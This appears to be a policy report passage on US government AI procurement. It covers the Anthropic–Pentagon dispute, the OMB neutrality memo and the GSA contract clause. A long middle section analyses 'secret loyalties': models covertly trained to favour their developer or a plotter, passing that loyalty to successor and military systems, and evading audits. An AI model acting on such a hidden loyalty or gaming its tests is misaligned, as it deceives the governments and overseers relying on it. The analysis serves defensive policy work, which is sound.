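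Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, filed a brief supporting the Pentagon. After Lin's ruling, Thayer argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that she had given too little weight to this uncertainty. He wrote that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier the military depends on creates a problem when it reserves control over lawful uses.

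Anthropic's power still fell short of a veto, because refusing to supply Claude would take away one tool without stopping the Pentagon's decision. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude or technically enforce its two limits, and it had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon had also accepted both limits for about two years. During that time it granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and it raised no supply-chain concern.

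A developer's refusal is closer to a veto when the government can't easily switch to another supplier. In February 2026, switching was hard. Michael has since said that the Pentagon made a mistake by relying on a single model. Several suppliers now serve its classified networks, so one company's refusal matters much less. Refusals would matter more if every leading developer refused the same use.

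### The case for a supplier's refusal

Anthropic's argument about weapons is essentially a product warning. A company that trains a model knows some of its failures better than the customer does, and Anthropic had concluded from training and testing Claude that it was not safe for this use. In an email of 15 January, Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from knowledge of how the models behave and that he was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. An aircraft manufacturer that refused to approve a plane for a certain manoeuvre would be making the same kind of judgement. The warning would no longer apply if the models became reliable enough.

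The surveillance limit is different, because Claude is probably quite good at sorting through large amounts of personal data. Here Anthropic was making a judgement about the law. A legal rule that was adequate when analysts had to read messages one at a time may protect people much less when a model can read every message. In that case, "lawful" use includes far more than legislators considered. The government also interprets the law for itself, often in secret, so outsiders can't easily check whether it keeps a promise to stay within the law.

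The obvious reply is that Congress should fix the law. A company that fills the gap by contract is making public policy, and its executives might draw the next line somewhere less popular. I find no way around this objection in principle, but

 the limit bound only Anthropic's own product. The Pentagon remained free to do the same surveillance with another company's model, and Congress remained free to permit or forbid it.

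The two sides agree more than their public statements suggest. Lin wrote that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes, and Thayer accepts that a company may turn down the government's business. The remaining dispute is whether the government may do more than take its business elsewhere. The full set of measures would cost Anthropic far more than losing one customer's contract. The company estimated that they would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and cost it several billion dollars in 2026.

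Such a penalty also affects companies outside the dispute. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk a designation. Anthropic makes a similar argument about American companies in general in its rehearing petition, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The supporting briefs in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) suggest that the worry is widespread. Former service secretaries, retired senior officers, industry associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google all backed Anthropic, while Thayer's was the only outside brief for the Pentagon. The number of briefs doesn't decide the legal question, but retired military leaders have no obvious wish to give software companies a veto.

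The government's conduct also weakened its claim that Anthropic was dangerous. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, its new model with strong cybersecurity skills. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it.

### OpenAI's terms from the same week

Huamani reported that OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. OpenAI accepted lawful use as the general standard and relied for protection on a surveillance clause, its classifiers and employees with security clearances.

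The two companies had therefore chosen different kinds of control. Anthropic wanted to rule out two uses even where the law allowed them, but had no means of seeing or stopping a violation. OpenAI conceded more in its contract but kept more technical control. In an internal memo of 27 February, later published by the news site The Information, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the customer, but his criticism had some basis, because a classifier cannot distinguish a request to summarise one person's messages in a criminal investigation from the same request in a programme that covers millions of people. Anthropic's written ban had a similar weakness, since it depended on the Pentagon to report its own violations.

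The Pentagon said it feared a supplier that could interfere with a model during an operation. Anthropic could not do this, but OpenAI's classifiers can block an action as it happens, if they work as the company describes. Unless the blacked-out section on oversight in OpenAI's contract lets the Pentagon overrule the classifiers, the comparison suggests that the Pentagon objected less to a supplier's technical power than to its claim to decide which lawful uses were acceptable.

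### Replacing Claude

Moving off Claude took longer than the six months Trump had allowed. In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by early September. On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven, the targeting system, had switched months earlier.

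The military had relied heavily on Claude until then. The Washington Examiner cites a Washington Post report that Claude, used through Maven, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the campaign. The Pentagon was fighting a war with a model whose maker it had called an unacceptable threat. Lin took such conduct as a sign that the Pentagon's fear was not genuine. A more charitable explanation is that removing a working system in the middle of a war may be more dangerous than keeping it for a few months.

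Michael said the change had "been great" and told reporters that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. He had led the fight against Anthropic, and he gave no test results. The Pentagon has also not published a comparison of what the models recommend, which would be more important because models from different developers can give different advice on the same crisis. His argument for having several suppliers is stronger. The leading model changes every few months, and a department that can switch quickly is less exposed to any one company's rules, prices or mistakes.

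### Open limits and influence through training

A government can deal more easily with an open limit than with a slant trained into a model, because officials who don't notice the slant in a memo have no reason to respond to it. Officials can read an open limit before they sign a contract, negotiate over it, take it to court or buy from someone else. The Pentagon did nearly all of this within a few months. Voters can also find out about the limit and form an opinion.

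Openly stated limits can do more immediate damage than hidden changes to a model. A ban on a whole category of use may leave soldiers without a tool they need, while a slight hidden bias might change one decision in a hundred. A company that announces limits has also shown that it is willing to put its own judgement above the customer's, and the Pentagon treated this as a reason to suspect hidden changes as well. Anthropic's objections do reveal a possible motive, but the inference is weak because a company planning to tamper with its model would do better to sign the contract and keep quiet than to argue in public for weeks and offer to leave.

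Getting the terms it demanded would not have protected the Pentagon from tampering either. In a court filing, the government said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model "regardless of" the department's contractual rights. Lin concluded that Anthropic could not have removed this fear by accepting the Pentagon's terms. An "any lawful use" term governs what the customer may ask and does not affect the model's answers.

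The dispute may have made hidden influence more attractive by showing developers that openly objecting to a military use could cost them billions of dollars. A developer could instead accept every term and train its model to be slow, vague or discouraging on that subject, which the Pentagon would find much harder to prove. Nobody has shown that a developer has done this. But a government that wants to know its suppliers' reservations has reason to make disclosing them less risky than hiding them. For example, it could ask developers to disclose the refusals they have trained into a model and treat an undisclosed one as a breach of contract.

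## Secret loyalties: could a model covertly serve its developer?

A developer could accept every contract term a government asks for and still have trained its model to favour the company. If someone did this on purpose and hid it, the model would have a secret loyalty. There is no known case in government, so the concern is hypothetical, and it depends on several assumptions all being true.

### What counts as a secret loyalty

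The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Joe Kwon and colleagues, defines a model as secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. That actor, called the principal, could be an executive at the developer, or a foreign state that has tampered with the model without the developer's knowledge. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the paper by the AI strategy research group Forethought, adds that someone must have caused the loyalty intentionally.

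Banerjee's *Secretly Loyal AIs* (2025) also requires the loyalty to be difficult to uncover. The difficulty may be technical, or company policy may keep evaluators from getting the information they need. So even a loyalty that is technically easy to detect could stay secret if nobody outside the company is allowed to look for it.

A tester can look for secret loyalty by comparing how a model treats its principal, the party it may be loyal to, with how it treats similar people or companies. The essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* (2026) lists some signs. The model may promote the principal's interests at other people's expense, work better or drop its usual rules when it thinks the principal is asking, or trust the principal more than the evidence justifies. A tester can measure these differences even if "loyalty" is not a meaningful word for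 a language model, which lacks the continuity of a person, a doubt one reader raised in a reply to Banerjee's *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026).

The table distinguishes a secret loyalty from three related problems, using the earlier example of a minister who asks about outside testing of AI models.

| | Did someone intend it? | Does it favour a particular actor? | Is it hidden? | Example |
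|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open bias | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | The model's published specification tells it to prefer voluntary rules |
| Backdoor | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes | A trigger phrase makes the model leave out one option |
| Accidental fault | No | Usually not | Sometimes | Training has made the model wary of all regulation, though nobody wanted that |
| Secret loyalty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Someone trained the model to weaken the case for testing because tests would cost the developer money |

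Open and secret loyalties need different remedies. Kwon and colleagues argue that public scrutiny, market pressure and regulation can deal with an open loyalty because people can read about it and object. With an ordinary backdoor, the attacker decides in advance what triggers it and what the model then does. In *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, Kwon explains that a fully developed secret loyalty is a general goal, and the model works out which action would serve it. A tester who searches for a trigger may find nothing because there is no fixed trigger.

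A model can also become loyal to its maker by accident. Grok, which looked up Elon Musk's opinions, is an apparent example. The essay on schemer motivations considers accidental loyalty less dangerous, because no one has planned to exploit it and the company is more likely to report and fix it. But if accidental loyalties turn out to be common, an executive whose deliberate one is discovered could more easily claim that it arose by accident in training.

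### How broad a loyalty can be

Kwon and colleagues' research agenda describes secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty affects the model's behaviour, from only when a particular trigger appears to everything the model does, with the model always looking for an opportunity. Action breadth is the range of things the model may do for its principal, from one action the attacker chose beforehand to whatever the model judges most useful.

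If a model's loyalty were narrow in both activation and actions, it might recommend against one named bill whenever an official asked about it. If only the activation were broad, the model might praise its developer's security record in any document where the subject came up. If only the actions were broad, it might stay neutral until someone asked about buying AI, then use whichever argument or omission would best help the company. If both were broad, the model would be something like a spy on the ministry's staff, doing good work most of the time while waiting for an important chance to help its developer.

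Banerjee worries most about broad secret loyalties, but experiments so far have mostly produced narrow ones. In replies to readers of his post, Kwon stressed that a narrow loyalty, where a model subtly favours somebody, is quite different from a broad one, where it reasons strategically about how to advance that person's interests.

### The argument for taking the threat seriously

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the best-known case in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They fear that a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a state, even an established democracy. Their argument about developers comes down to five premises:

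1. Someone powerful at a developer has a motive to make a model serve them.
2. A few people can alter the model's training without their colleagues noticing.
3. The model is capable enough to help its principal and to hide that it is doing so.
4. The checks that the developer and the government run don't find the loyalty.
5. The government relies on the model for important work.

If all five hold, the principal can influence the state without its knowledge. In the extreme case, the principal orders loyal military systems to take over.

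An argument with five premises can sound more probable than it is. If each premise independently had a 50% chance of being true, the chance of all five being true would be about 3% (0.5⁵). These premises aren't independent, though, because one development could make three of them much more likely. If AI systems took over most AI research, fewer people would be watching how the company trained its models, the models would be more capable, and auditors with weaker AI would struggle to check them.

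In August 2025, Davidson put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10% and called the number "very made up" (AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*). His estimate covers coups by presidents as well as by companies. He thinks a coup is technically harder for a company, because a president can openly order the government to install AI that obeys him, while a company has to hide its AI's loyalty.

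### Who would want one

A developer benefits from light regulation, favourable purchasing rules and large contracts, but it can pursue all of these by lobbying, which is legal and far less risky than rigging a model. A secret loyalty makes more sense for someone who wants more than lobbying can deliver, or who wants power personally rather than for the company.

Forethought considers an executive at a leading developer the most likely principal. Davidson told AXRP that he expects chief executives to use their AI to increase their influence a little at a time, and cited the changes to Grok's prompts as an example. Those changes are weak evidence that an executive would give a model a secret loyalty, because a prompt edit that millions of users can notice is a much smaller step than a hidden loyalty in the weights. Davidson also said that executives might be unwilling to go that far. Forethought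 expects many would-be plotters to act only if they happened to have an easy chance. If so, even safeguards that a determined executive could remove would prevent many attempts.

AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, suggested that a plotter might hesitate because a model that can hide its loyalty from everyone else might also be hiding its own aims from the plotter. The head of an AI company already has a comfortable life, he argued, so even a one-in-20 chance of handing power to a machine with unknown goals is a bad bet. Davidson replied that a company willing to deploy the model anyway has already accepted most of that risk. He conceded that fear of losing control of the model would be some restraint, since a plotter would probably have to spread it through the military faster than rival companies spread theirs. The essay on schemer motivations is more pessimistic, suggesting that many attackers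 might accept a 90% risk of an AI takeover for a 10% chance of a loyal superintelligence, but it offers no evidence about real executives.

Banerjee and Aarne, in their report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, list nation-states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations as actors who might tamper with a model. An honest developer could therefore unknowingly sell a government a model with secret loyalties, so a government that trusts the company's executives still has a reason to check the model.

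### Whether colleagues would notice

Forethought concedes that it would currently be very difficult to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing, because the work takes a lot of technical effort. Sceptics can add that many people at a frontier developer write the training code, assemble the data and test the results. These people have friends outside the company and often move to its competitors, so a plot that needed many of them would probably leak.

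Someone who hid a plot from colleagues would still leave evidence. Many companies require a second person to approve each code change and tie the change to its author's verified identity, as Banerjee notes in a footnote to the LessWrong version of *Secretly Loyal AIs*. The records and the model's weights can also remain after the plot is over. Davidson imagines a company training a secretly loyal model and someone discovering the loyalty five years later by running a new test on the stored weights. Banerjee recommends that companies never delete the weights of retired models, so that auditors can run such tests. A developer caught this way could expect to lose its government customers, and those responsible might go to prison.

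Anthropic's experience suggests that companies don't always keep such tight control of training. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes problems that the company disclosed in August. In one, Anthropic trained a production model directly on misaligned behaviour. In another, agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. Neither involved a secret loyalty, and outsiders know about both because Anthropic published them. Both support the sceptics' claim that problems leave traces, but the first also shows that unwanted training can get into a production run.

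The sceptics' point about staff will weaken as AI does more of the work. Banerjee and Aarne mention that Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had AI write all of his code in December 2025, and the practice has spread since. People still direct and review that work. In Forethought's scenario they eventually stop, because a chief executive replaces researchers with AI systems that obey only him. He then has few colleagues left to deceive when he orders those systems to make the next model secretly loyal.

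Banerjee sees an advantage for defenders even then, because a human attacker still has to tell the AI systems what to do, probably in ordinary language. The company can monitor its staff's requests, which should remain readable even if the AI's own work becomes too complex to follow. Monitoring would work well against a rogue engineer but less well against a chief executive, who may demand unmonitored access and who employs the people reading the logs.

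### When an attack becomes worthwhile

Banerjee argued in 2025 that an attacker would gain nothing valuable by making Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model released that year, secretly loyal, because it wasn't clever enough to do much for whoever it served or to hide what it was doing. If it had been loyal to Anthropic's chief executive, users would soon have found out, and the public outcry would have hurt him more than the loyalty helped.

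He expects a rational attacker to wait until a model can carry out a coup, make later models loyal, or persuade the people in charge to accept AI that serves the attacker. He thinks the ability to make later models loyal will come first, and he bases this on the risk of getting caught. Developers replace their models often, so an attacker whose model can't pass on its loyalty has to tamper with each new version and may be caught each time. If the model can pass on its loyalty, the attacker doesn't have to tamper again. But the first model with this ability might need a lot of time and computing power to use it, which could attract attention, so a careful attacker would wait for a better one.

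Banerjee's 2026 post sets out three conditions for catastrophic harm. First, the attacker must be able to produce the intended loyalty without side effects that reveal it, which he thinks is possible now or soon will be. Second, the model must be able to hide the loyalty. He considers this the least certain condition because developers can read much of the reasoning that models write out before they act. Third, the model must be capable enough, and deployed in the right places, to make a difference. He expects models to meet this last condition when AI can automate AI research, and expects secret loyalties to become a serious risk "probably within a few years". Davidson's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) places the danger at a similar point, when AI matches human experts at AI research.

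Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of early 2026 lacked the intelligence, agency and awareness of their situation needed to scheme on someone's behalf. That judgement is quickly becoming outdated. By August, Anthropic had an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Customers can't test a model that a company uses only internally, even though that model may help build the one they buy.

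These thresholds are for coups and similar catastrophes. Biasing policy advice takes much less ability, since a model doesn't need a plan for seizing power to list its developer's preferred option first. Banerjee's point that users would notice applies better to crude favouritism, such as Grok's visible searches, than to a slight bias on one subject, which a tester might need millions of outputs to find. So today's models are probably capable enough for this milder kind of secret loyalty. But the developer would gain much less from it, and would still face ruin if someone found out.

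### From one model to its successors, and to the army

Whether a model can pass its loyalty on to later models matters to the coup argument because the model an attacker can reach today probably won't be the one running important systems later. Forethought describes a chain in which a company's internal AI helps build its next model and makes it loyal too, and so on, until a loyal model designs systems for the military. By the time the military tests those systems, the original tampering may be several model generations old, and the company's loyal AI may have put great effort into making sure they pass.

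Nobody has demonstrated a secretly loyal model making its successors loyal too. Researchers have shown that a simple preference, such as fondness for a particular country, can carry over from one model to another during training. Kwon points out that a large gap remains between that and a strategic goal that includes making successors loyal. He also sees an opportunity for defenders. A loyal model could help the person it serves in many ways, but it can pass on its loyalty only by affecting how the company builds the next model, through the data, design decisions, weights or written rules. The company can monitor these closely, provided that the AI systems it uses to do so aren't already loyal to the same person.

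The last step, passing a secret loyalty from a company's model to an army's systems, may be the hardest. Davidson doesn't expect a general-purpose model to control drones and robots directly, so it would have to help design hundreds of specialised systems that work together and leave whoever it secretly serves in control of them all. Military contractors would review the designs, and armed forces already look for foreign sabotage. Davidson told AXRP that passing on the loyalty in this way might prove impossible.

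A plotter might not need the whole army, because military coups often succeed when a small force convinces everyone else that it has already won. Davidson suggested that a coup could succeed if 10% of military AI systems were secretly loyal and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. No country has yet replaced its soldiers with autonomous machines on anything like this scale. Governments do already rely on frontier models for drafting, analysis and help with targeting, which is enough reliance for biased advice to be a risk, but not yet enough for a coup.

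### How good the checks are

Researchers have trained secret loyalties into open-weight models, and black-box audits, in which the auditor can only question the model, failed to detect them. This is the strongest evidence that checks would miss a secret loyalty. But the loyalties were narrow, and a developer can also examine its own weights, training data and records.

Banerjee argues that defenders will find secret loyalties easier to deal with than models that go wrong by accident, partly because there are few suspects. He counts about 25 high-priority principals, mainly senior officials and heads of AI companies, and 500 to 2,000 more if the list includes every insider with access to training systems. An auditor can test for loyalty to each of them. Kwon makes the same point but warns that each test takes a lot of work, because the auditor has to examine the model's behaviour in many settings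 and separate real favouritism from noise. A government worried about its supplier can at least start by testing for loyalty to the company and its leaders.

A model that takes orders from its principal must be able to recognise that person. The essay on schemer motivations suggests that testers could pose as the principal to see whether the model's behaviour changes, but acknowledges that a competent attacker would prepare the model for obvious versions of this test. More generally, an attacker who knows which tests the company uses can keep adjusting the model until it passes. Davidson therefore wants developers to keep the details of the tests from the people who train the model.

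Banerjee also proposes that governments buy models from several developers and have them check each other's work. One person is unlikely to have corrupted them all, so the others should flag anything odd in a corrupted model's answers. This should work for software, where a second model can point to a security hole and a programmer can confirm it. It would work less well for policy advice, because models from different developers already disagree about what a state should do in a crisis, so disagreement would be only weak evidence of disloyalty. Banerjee also thinks it more likely than not that one company's models will become far more capable than the rest, which would leave governments without an equally capable model for comparison.

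Catching an attacker helps more than finding an accidental fault, because the company can fire the attacker and retrain the model, whereas an accidental fault may come back in the next training run. But if the attacker is the chief executive, this advantage depends on an independent board, a prosecutor or employees willing to speak out. Banerjee acknowledges a similar difficulty with foreign states, which can hack their way back in and are hard to prosecute.

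### Safeguards inside the companies

Banerjee and Aarne recommend several layers of defence. A company would first secure the systems that train and run its models, with strict access limits, tamper-proof logs and programmes to detect disloyal staff. It would then audit its data, screening out suspicious material and recording where all of it came from. It would audit the finished model by questioning it and examining its weights. Finally, it would monitor the model in use and block harmful actions, in case the earlier checks missed something. Banerjee and Aarne consider all these defences underdeveloped and doubt that market pressure alone will lead companies to fund the necessary research. They want US intelligence agencies to test the companies' security by trying to break in.

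Forethought's proposals focus on senior insiders. Different teams should control different stages of training, and several people should review all the code, so that no executive can change a model alone. The company should also train its models to refuse to help anyone create a secret loyalty. Right after training, it should compute a digital fingerprint of the weights and store copies of the fingerprint in several safe places. Changing any weight would change the fingerprint, so an agency could use it to confirm that it had installed the same model that testers examined. But the fingerprint wouldn't reveal a loyalty that was already in the weights when the company computed the fingerprint.

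Developers have made some of this public. In a 2026 risk report, Anthropic described how it monitors its training data and the simulated tasks its models practise on. It later clarified that its staff had tried to defeat only one key component of the monitoring system. The company also gave an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear but called for more analysis in places. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and the August edition has 186 pages. Few suppliers tell their customers this much about what might be wrong with a product. Still, Banerjee isn't confident that frontier developers have the monitoring, logging and security that his argument for optimism requires.

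In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes its published specification as a target that it trains its models towards and evaluates them against. But a reader commenting on *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* pointed out that a company could publish an admirable specification for its public chatbot and use a different one for a stronger internal model that does its research, security and lobbying. Forethought wants companies to show several outside parties the full specification of any model used for AI research or military work, and to publish a redacted version.

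## United States procurement terms: the neutrality memo and the GSA clause

A government can also limit a developer's influence through the contracts it signs to buy models. In December 2025 the White House budget office told US agencies to require political neutrality in their contracts for large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. The General Services Administration (GSA) then drafted a standard clause for AI purchases, which became mandatory in new GSA contracts on 19 October 2026. Both rules are mainly about ideological bias and government data, but some of their terms would also help an agency notice a model that favours its own developer.

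### The two principles

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on 23 July 2025. On 11 December, Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), told agencies how to apply it in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025).

The order sets two principles for the models that agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer truthfully when a user asks for facts or analysis. It must prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments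 into a model's answers, unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

This exception allows a model to give an official the best conservative case for a tariff, for example, if she asks for it. It also allows a developer to build in a slant, provided that the user can readily see it. Vought does not define "readily accessible", so it is unclear how visible the slant has to be. A preference trained into the weights and never disclosed would presumably break the rule, but one written into a published system prompt might not, even though few users would read the prompt.

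The word "intentionally" narrows the rule further. If xAI's explanation is right, nobody told Grok 4 to look up Elon Musk's opinions, so nobody intentionally built that judgment in. The rest of the neutrality principle does not depend on intent, but an agency relying on it would have to argue that deferring to a model's owner favours an ideological dogma. That would be even harder to argue about a model that plays down the case for testing AI companies, because the slant might serve only its maker's profits.

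Vought's memo applies to civilian and military departments and to any LLM they buy, however they use or modify it. It does not apply to national security systems, which have their own policies, though Vought encouraged agencies to follow the memo for those systems too where practicable. Its requirements therefore largely don't cover the models that help with intelligence analysis and targeting. Agencies also don't need neutrality terms for a model they get under a free open-source licence, but they should check the model before using it.

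The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise. GSA's current deal with OpenAI is due to run for about a year after that. If the memo expires, neutrality terms already in a contract would remain, but agencies signing new contracts would have the order's two principles without instructions for applying them.

### What agencies ask vendors for

Vought requires agencies to request four things whenever they invite offers for an LLM:

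- the acceptable use policy, which sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses
- a model, system or data card, which summarises the training, known risks and test scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides
- a way for users to report answers that break the two principles, which can be as simple as an email inbox

Large developers already publish most of this for all their customers, so the requirement adds little burden for them and gives an agency little new information. In the earlier example of a minister who asks about outside testing of AI models, the use policy could explain why the model refused to write sample attacks, but none of the four items would explain why it listed voluntary testing first.

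An agency could learn much more from the memo's optional requests. It may ask for the system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, and the steps the developer took in training to keep answers factual. It may ask what training took place abroad and whether the model was modified to comply with another government's rules. If the vendor did not develop the model, the agency may ask what the vendor added to it. It may also ask for the methods and results of the developer's bias tests, in several languages where necessary. Testing in several languages would have mattered for Moonshot's Kimi model, which agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points far more often in Chinese than in English.

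Vought gives "prompt pairs" on political topics as an example of a bias test. A tester might ask a model for a speech supporting a tax cut and then for one opposing it, and compare how long, warm and persuasive the two speeches are. The same method would work for testing whether a model favors its developer's interests. An agency could ask for one memo recommending a contract with the developer and another recommending a contract with a rival.

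Agencies decide whether they need these extra disclosures, and Vought advises them to avoid requiring sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where practicable. Developers guard their weights closely, so requiring them might leave an agency with few sellers. But without the weights, an agency has to judge the model mainly by its answers and the developer's paperwork.

Many agencies buy from a reseller or from a contractor that has built the model into a larger product. Vought acknowledges that the information they get then depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate. Agencies still have some leverage, because he tells them to make the relevant requirements a condition of eligibility and payment. If a vendor refuses to correct a breach, the agency can end the contract.

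Vought gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and set up a process for staff to report biased answers. He also told them to add the new terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending a contract. Staff reports will probably catch crude bias like Grok's in 2025, but are less likely to catch an answer that leaves out an option.

### GSA's March draft

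GSA published its first draft clause on 6 March 2026, five days before Vought's deadline and a week after Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic's products. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes the draft as the most comprehensive attempt so far to define federal contractors' obligations to the government when they supply AI. The law firm presents the Anthropic dispute as part of the draft's background.

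That dispute's influence is clearest in the licence terms. Under GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a contractor would have had to let the government use its AI "for any lawful Government purpose". The clause would also have overridden any conflicting commercial terms or company policies, including vendors' safety policies, according to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*. This would have stopped developers from influencing civilian agencies through usage policies, except where a company's rule merely repeated the law.

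The draft also stated that the AI "must not refuse" to produce answers or analyses because of the company's "discretionary policies", but it did not require anyone to retrain the model or change its weights. A vendor would have had to switch off a filter or delete an instruction that enforced its own policy, but it could apparently have kept refusals that came from training, such as those in Claude Gov. A developer that wanted to keep a limit would therefore have had reason to train it into the weights, where an agency cannot read it.

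Another term would have allowed only American AI systems and banned any AI component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled. It would have excluded France's Mistral as well as China's DeepSeek. Read literally, it could also have covered foreign-maintained open-source software inside an American product. The term would not have limited the influence of American developers, and it would have left agencies with fewer independently built models to compare with those developers' models.

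The most useful term for finding a slant was the government's right to test the system at any time with its own benchmarks. The tests would run on the system "as deployed and configured for government users", as Jensen and colleagues recommended after testing models on foreign policy. The government could also keep its questions secret, so a developer could not train a model to pass the tests. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements, by contrast, provide for sharing test datasets with developers.

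A contractor had to notify the government within seven days of identifying a change to the model that materially increased bias or weakened its safeguards. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) points out that the same deadline in the final clause does not provide advance warning, because the seven days start when the contractor identifies the problem. A contractor that never tests for bias may not identify an increase, and so may never have to report one.

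The second term gave agencies time to try a new model before losing the old one. The contractor had to make a "reasonable effort" to provide both for at least 30 days before a major version change, or 15 days before a minor one. An agency could use that time to ask both models for the same memo repeatedly. A month is long enough to collect the roughly 1,560 memos per model needed to detect a five-point slant on a known topic.

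The draft also required a record of the steps a model took to reach an answer, including the sources it retrieved, with links and relevant excerpts. On a government system, this record would show any searches Grok made for Musk's posts, but not an opinion it had learned in training.

The draft also required contractors to provide documents on the AI's "known biases", including those arising from "commercial, political, or personal considerations". This is closer than anything in Vought's memo to a requirement to disclose whether a model favours its developer. But it covered only "existing commercial documentation", so a developer that had never studied the question would have nothing to provide, and someone who had secretly planted a bias would be unlikely to document it.

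Finally, GSA restricted what companies could learn from officials' prompts. Company staff could read government data only when strictly necessary, and the company could not use the data to train models or to inform its "strategy" or "other business decisions". Prompts show what officials are working on, so a developer that could read them might learn that an agency was drafting AI rules and start lobbying before anyone else knew. But staff who can't see prompts are also less likely to notice that someone is misusing the model.

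### What GSA changed

Industry strongly resisted the March draft, and GSA published a revision on 17 June. *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) requested comments by 3 August. GSA issued the final clause at the end of September. The table shows how five terms changed.

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
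| What it covers | Contracts for AI capabilities | Contracts in which an LLM processes government data | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow both principles; diversity, equity and inclusion named as a dogma | Contractor "must ensure" both principles; no named dogma | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity; the list of principles is gone |
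| Foreign AI | Banned | American AI preferred; ownership screened according to risk | Contractors need not pass foreign-control rules down to fully open models |
| Suspending use | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Contractor's share of the cost of removing a model that breaks the rules | Reasonable costs, no cap | A cap that the contracting officer fills in | At most 25% of the affected order |

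GSA dropped the licence for any lawful purpose in June, according to *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) and *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). The law firm PilieroMazza explains that the new licence covered only the purposes defined in each contract. That lets a company and an agency negotiate limits case by case, which the Pentagon had refused to do with Anthropic. The old licence also banned refusals, and it is less clear what happened to that ban. The detailed summary in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) does not mention one in the final clause.

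GSA first tightened its neutrality terms and then loosened them. The June draft barred contractors from embedding ideological judgments through methods including the selection of training data, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and system prompts. These are the main ways a developer can slant a model, so this was the most direct ban on deliberate slanting in any version, although it covered only partisan and ideological judgments. The final clause drops the ban and requires only reasonable efforts to make the model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity and acknowledge uncertainty. That helps with questions of fact, but a model can describe three policy options accurately and still always list the same one first.

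The right to test with government benchmarks, the seven-day notice and the period of access to a successor model all remained. Zava notes an exception for agencies that buy through a middleman. If another company controls the model's retirement, the contractor only has to tell the agency within five business days of learning of it and make best efforts to provide the successor once it is available. Developers can choose to give longer notice. On 30 September, Anthropic gave 61 days' notice that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model behind the State Department's StateChat until Trump's ban, on 30 November.

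GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a departure from its regulations that serves as policy until the agency withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. GSA has given no dates for the rulemaking. Officials could use the clause at once and had to use it from 19 October. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, GSA planned to add it on 6 November to the Multiple Award Schedule, its main set of standing contracts. Contracting officers may choose whether to add the clause to existing contracts, so it doesn't automatically cover the discounted deals that brought ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok into civilian agencies. OpenAI's new deal was due to start on 1 October, 18 days before the clause became mandatory.

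### Which channels the terms reach

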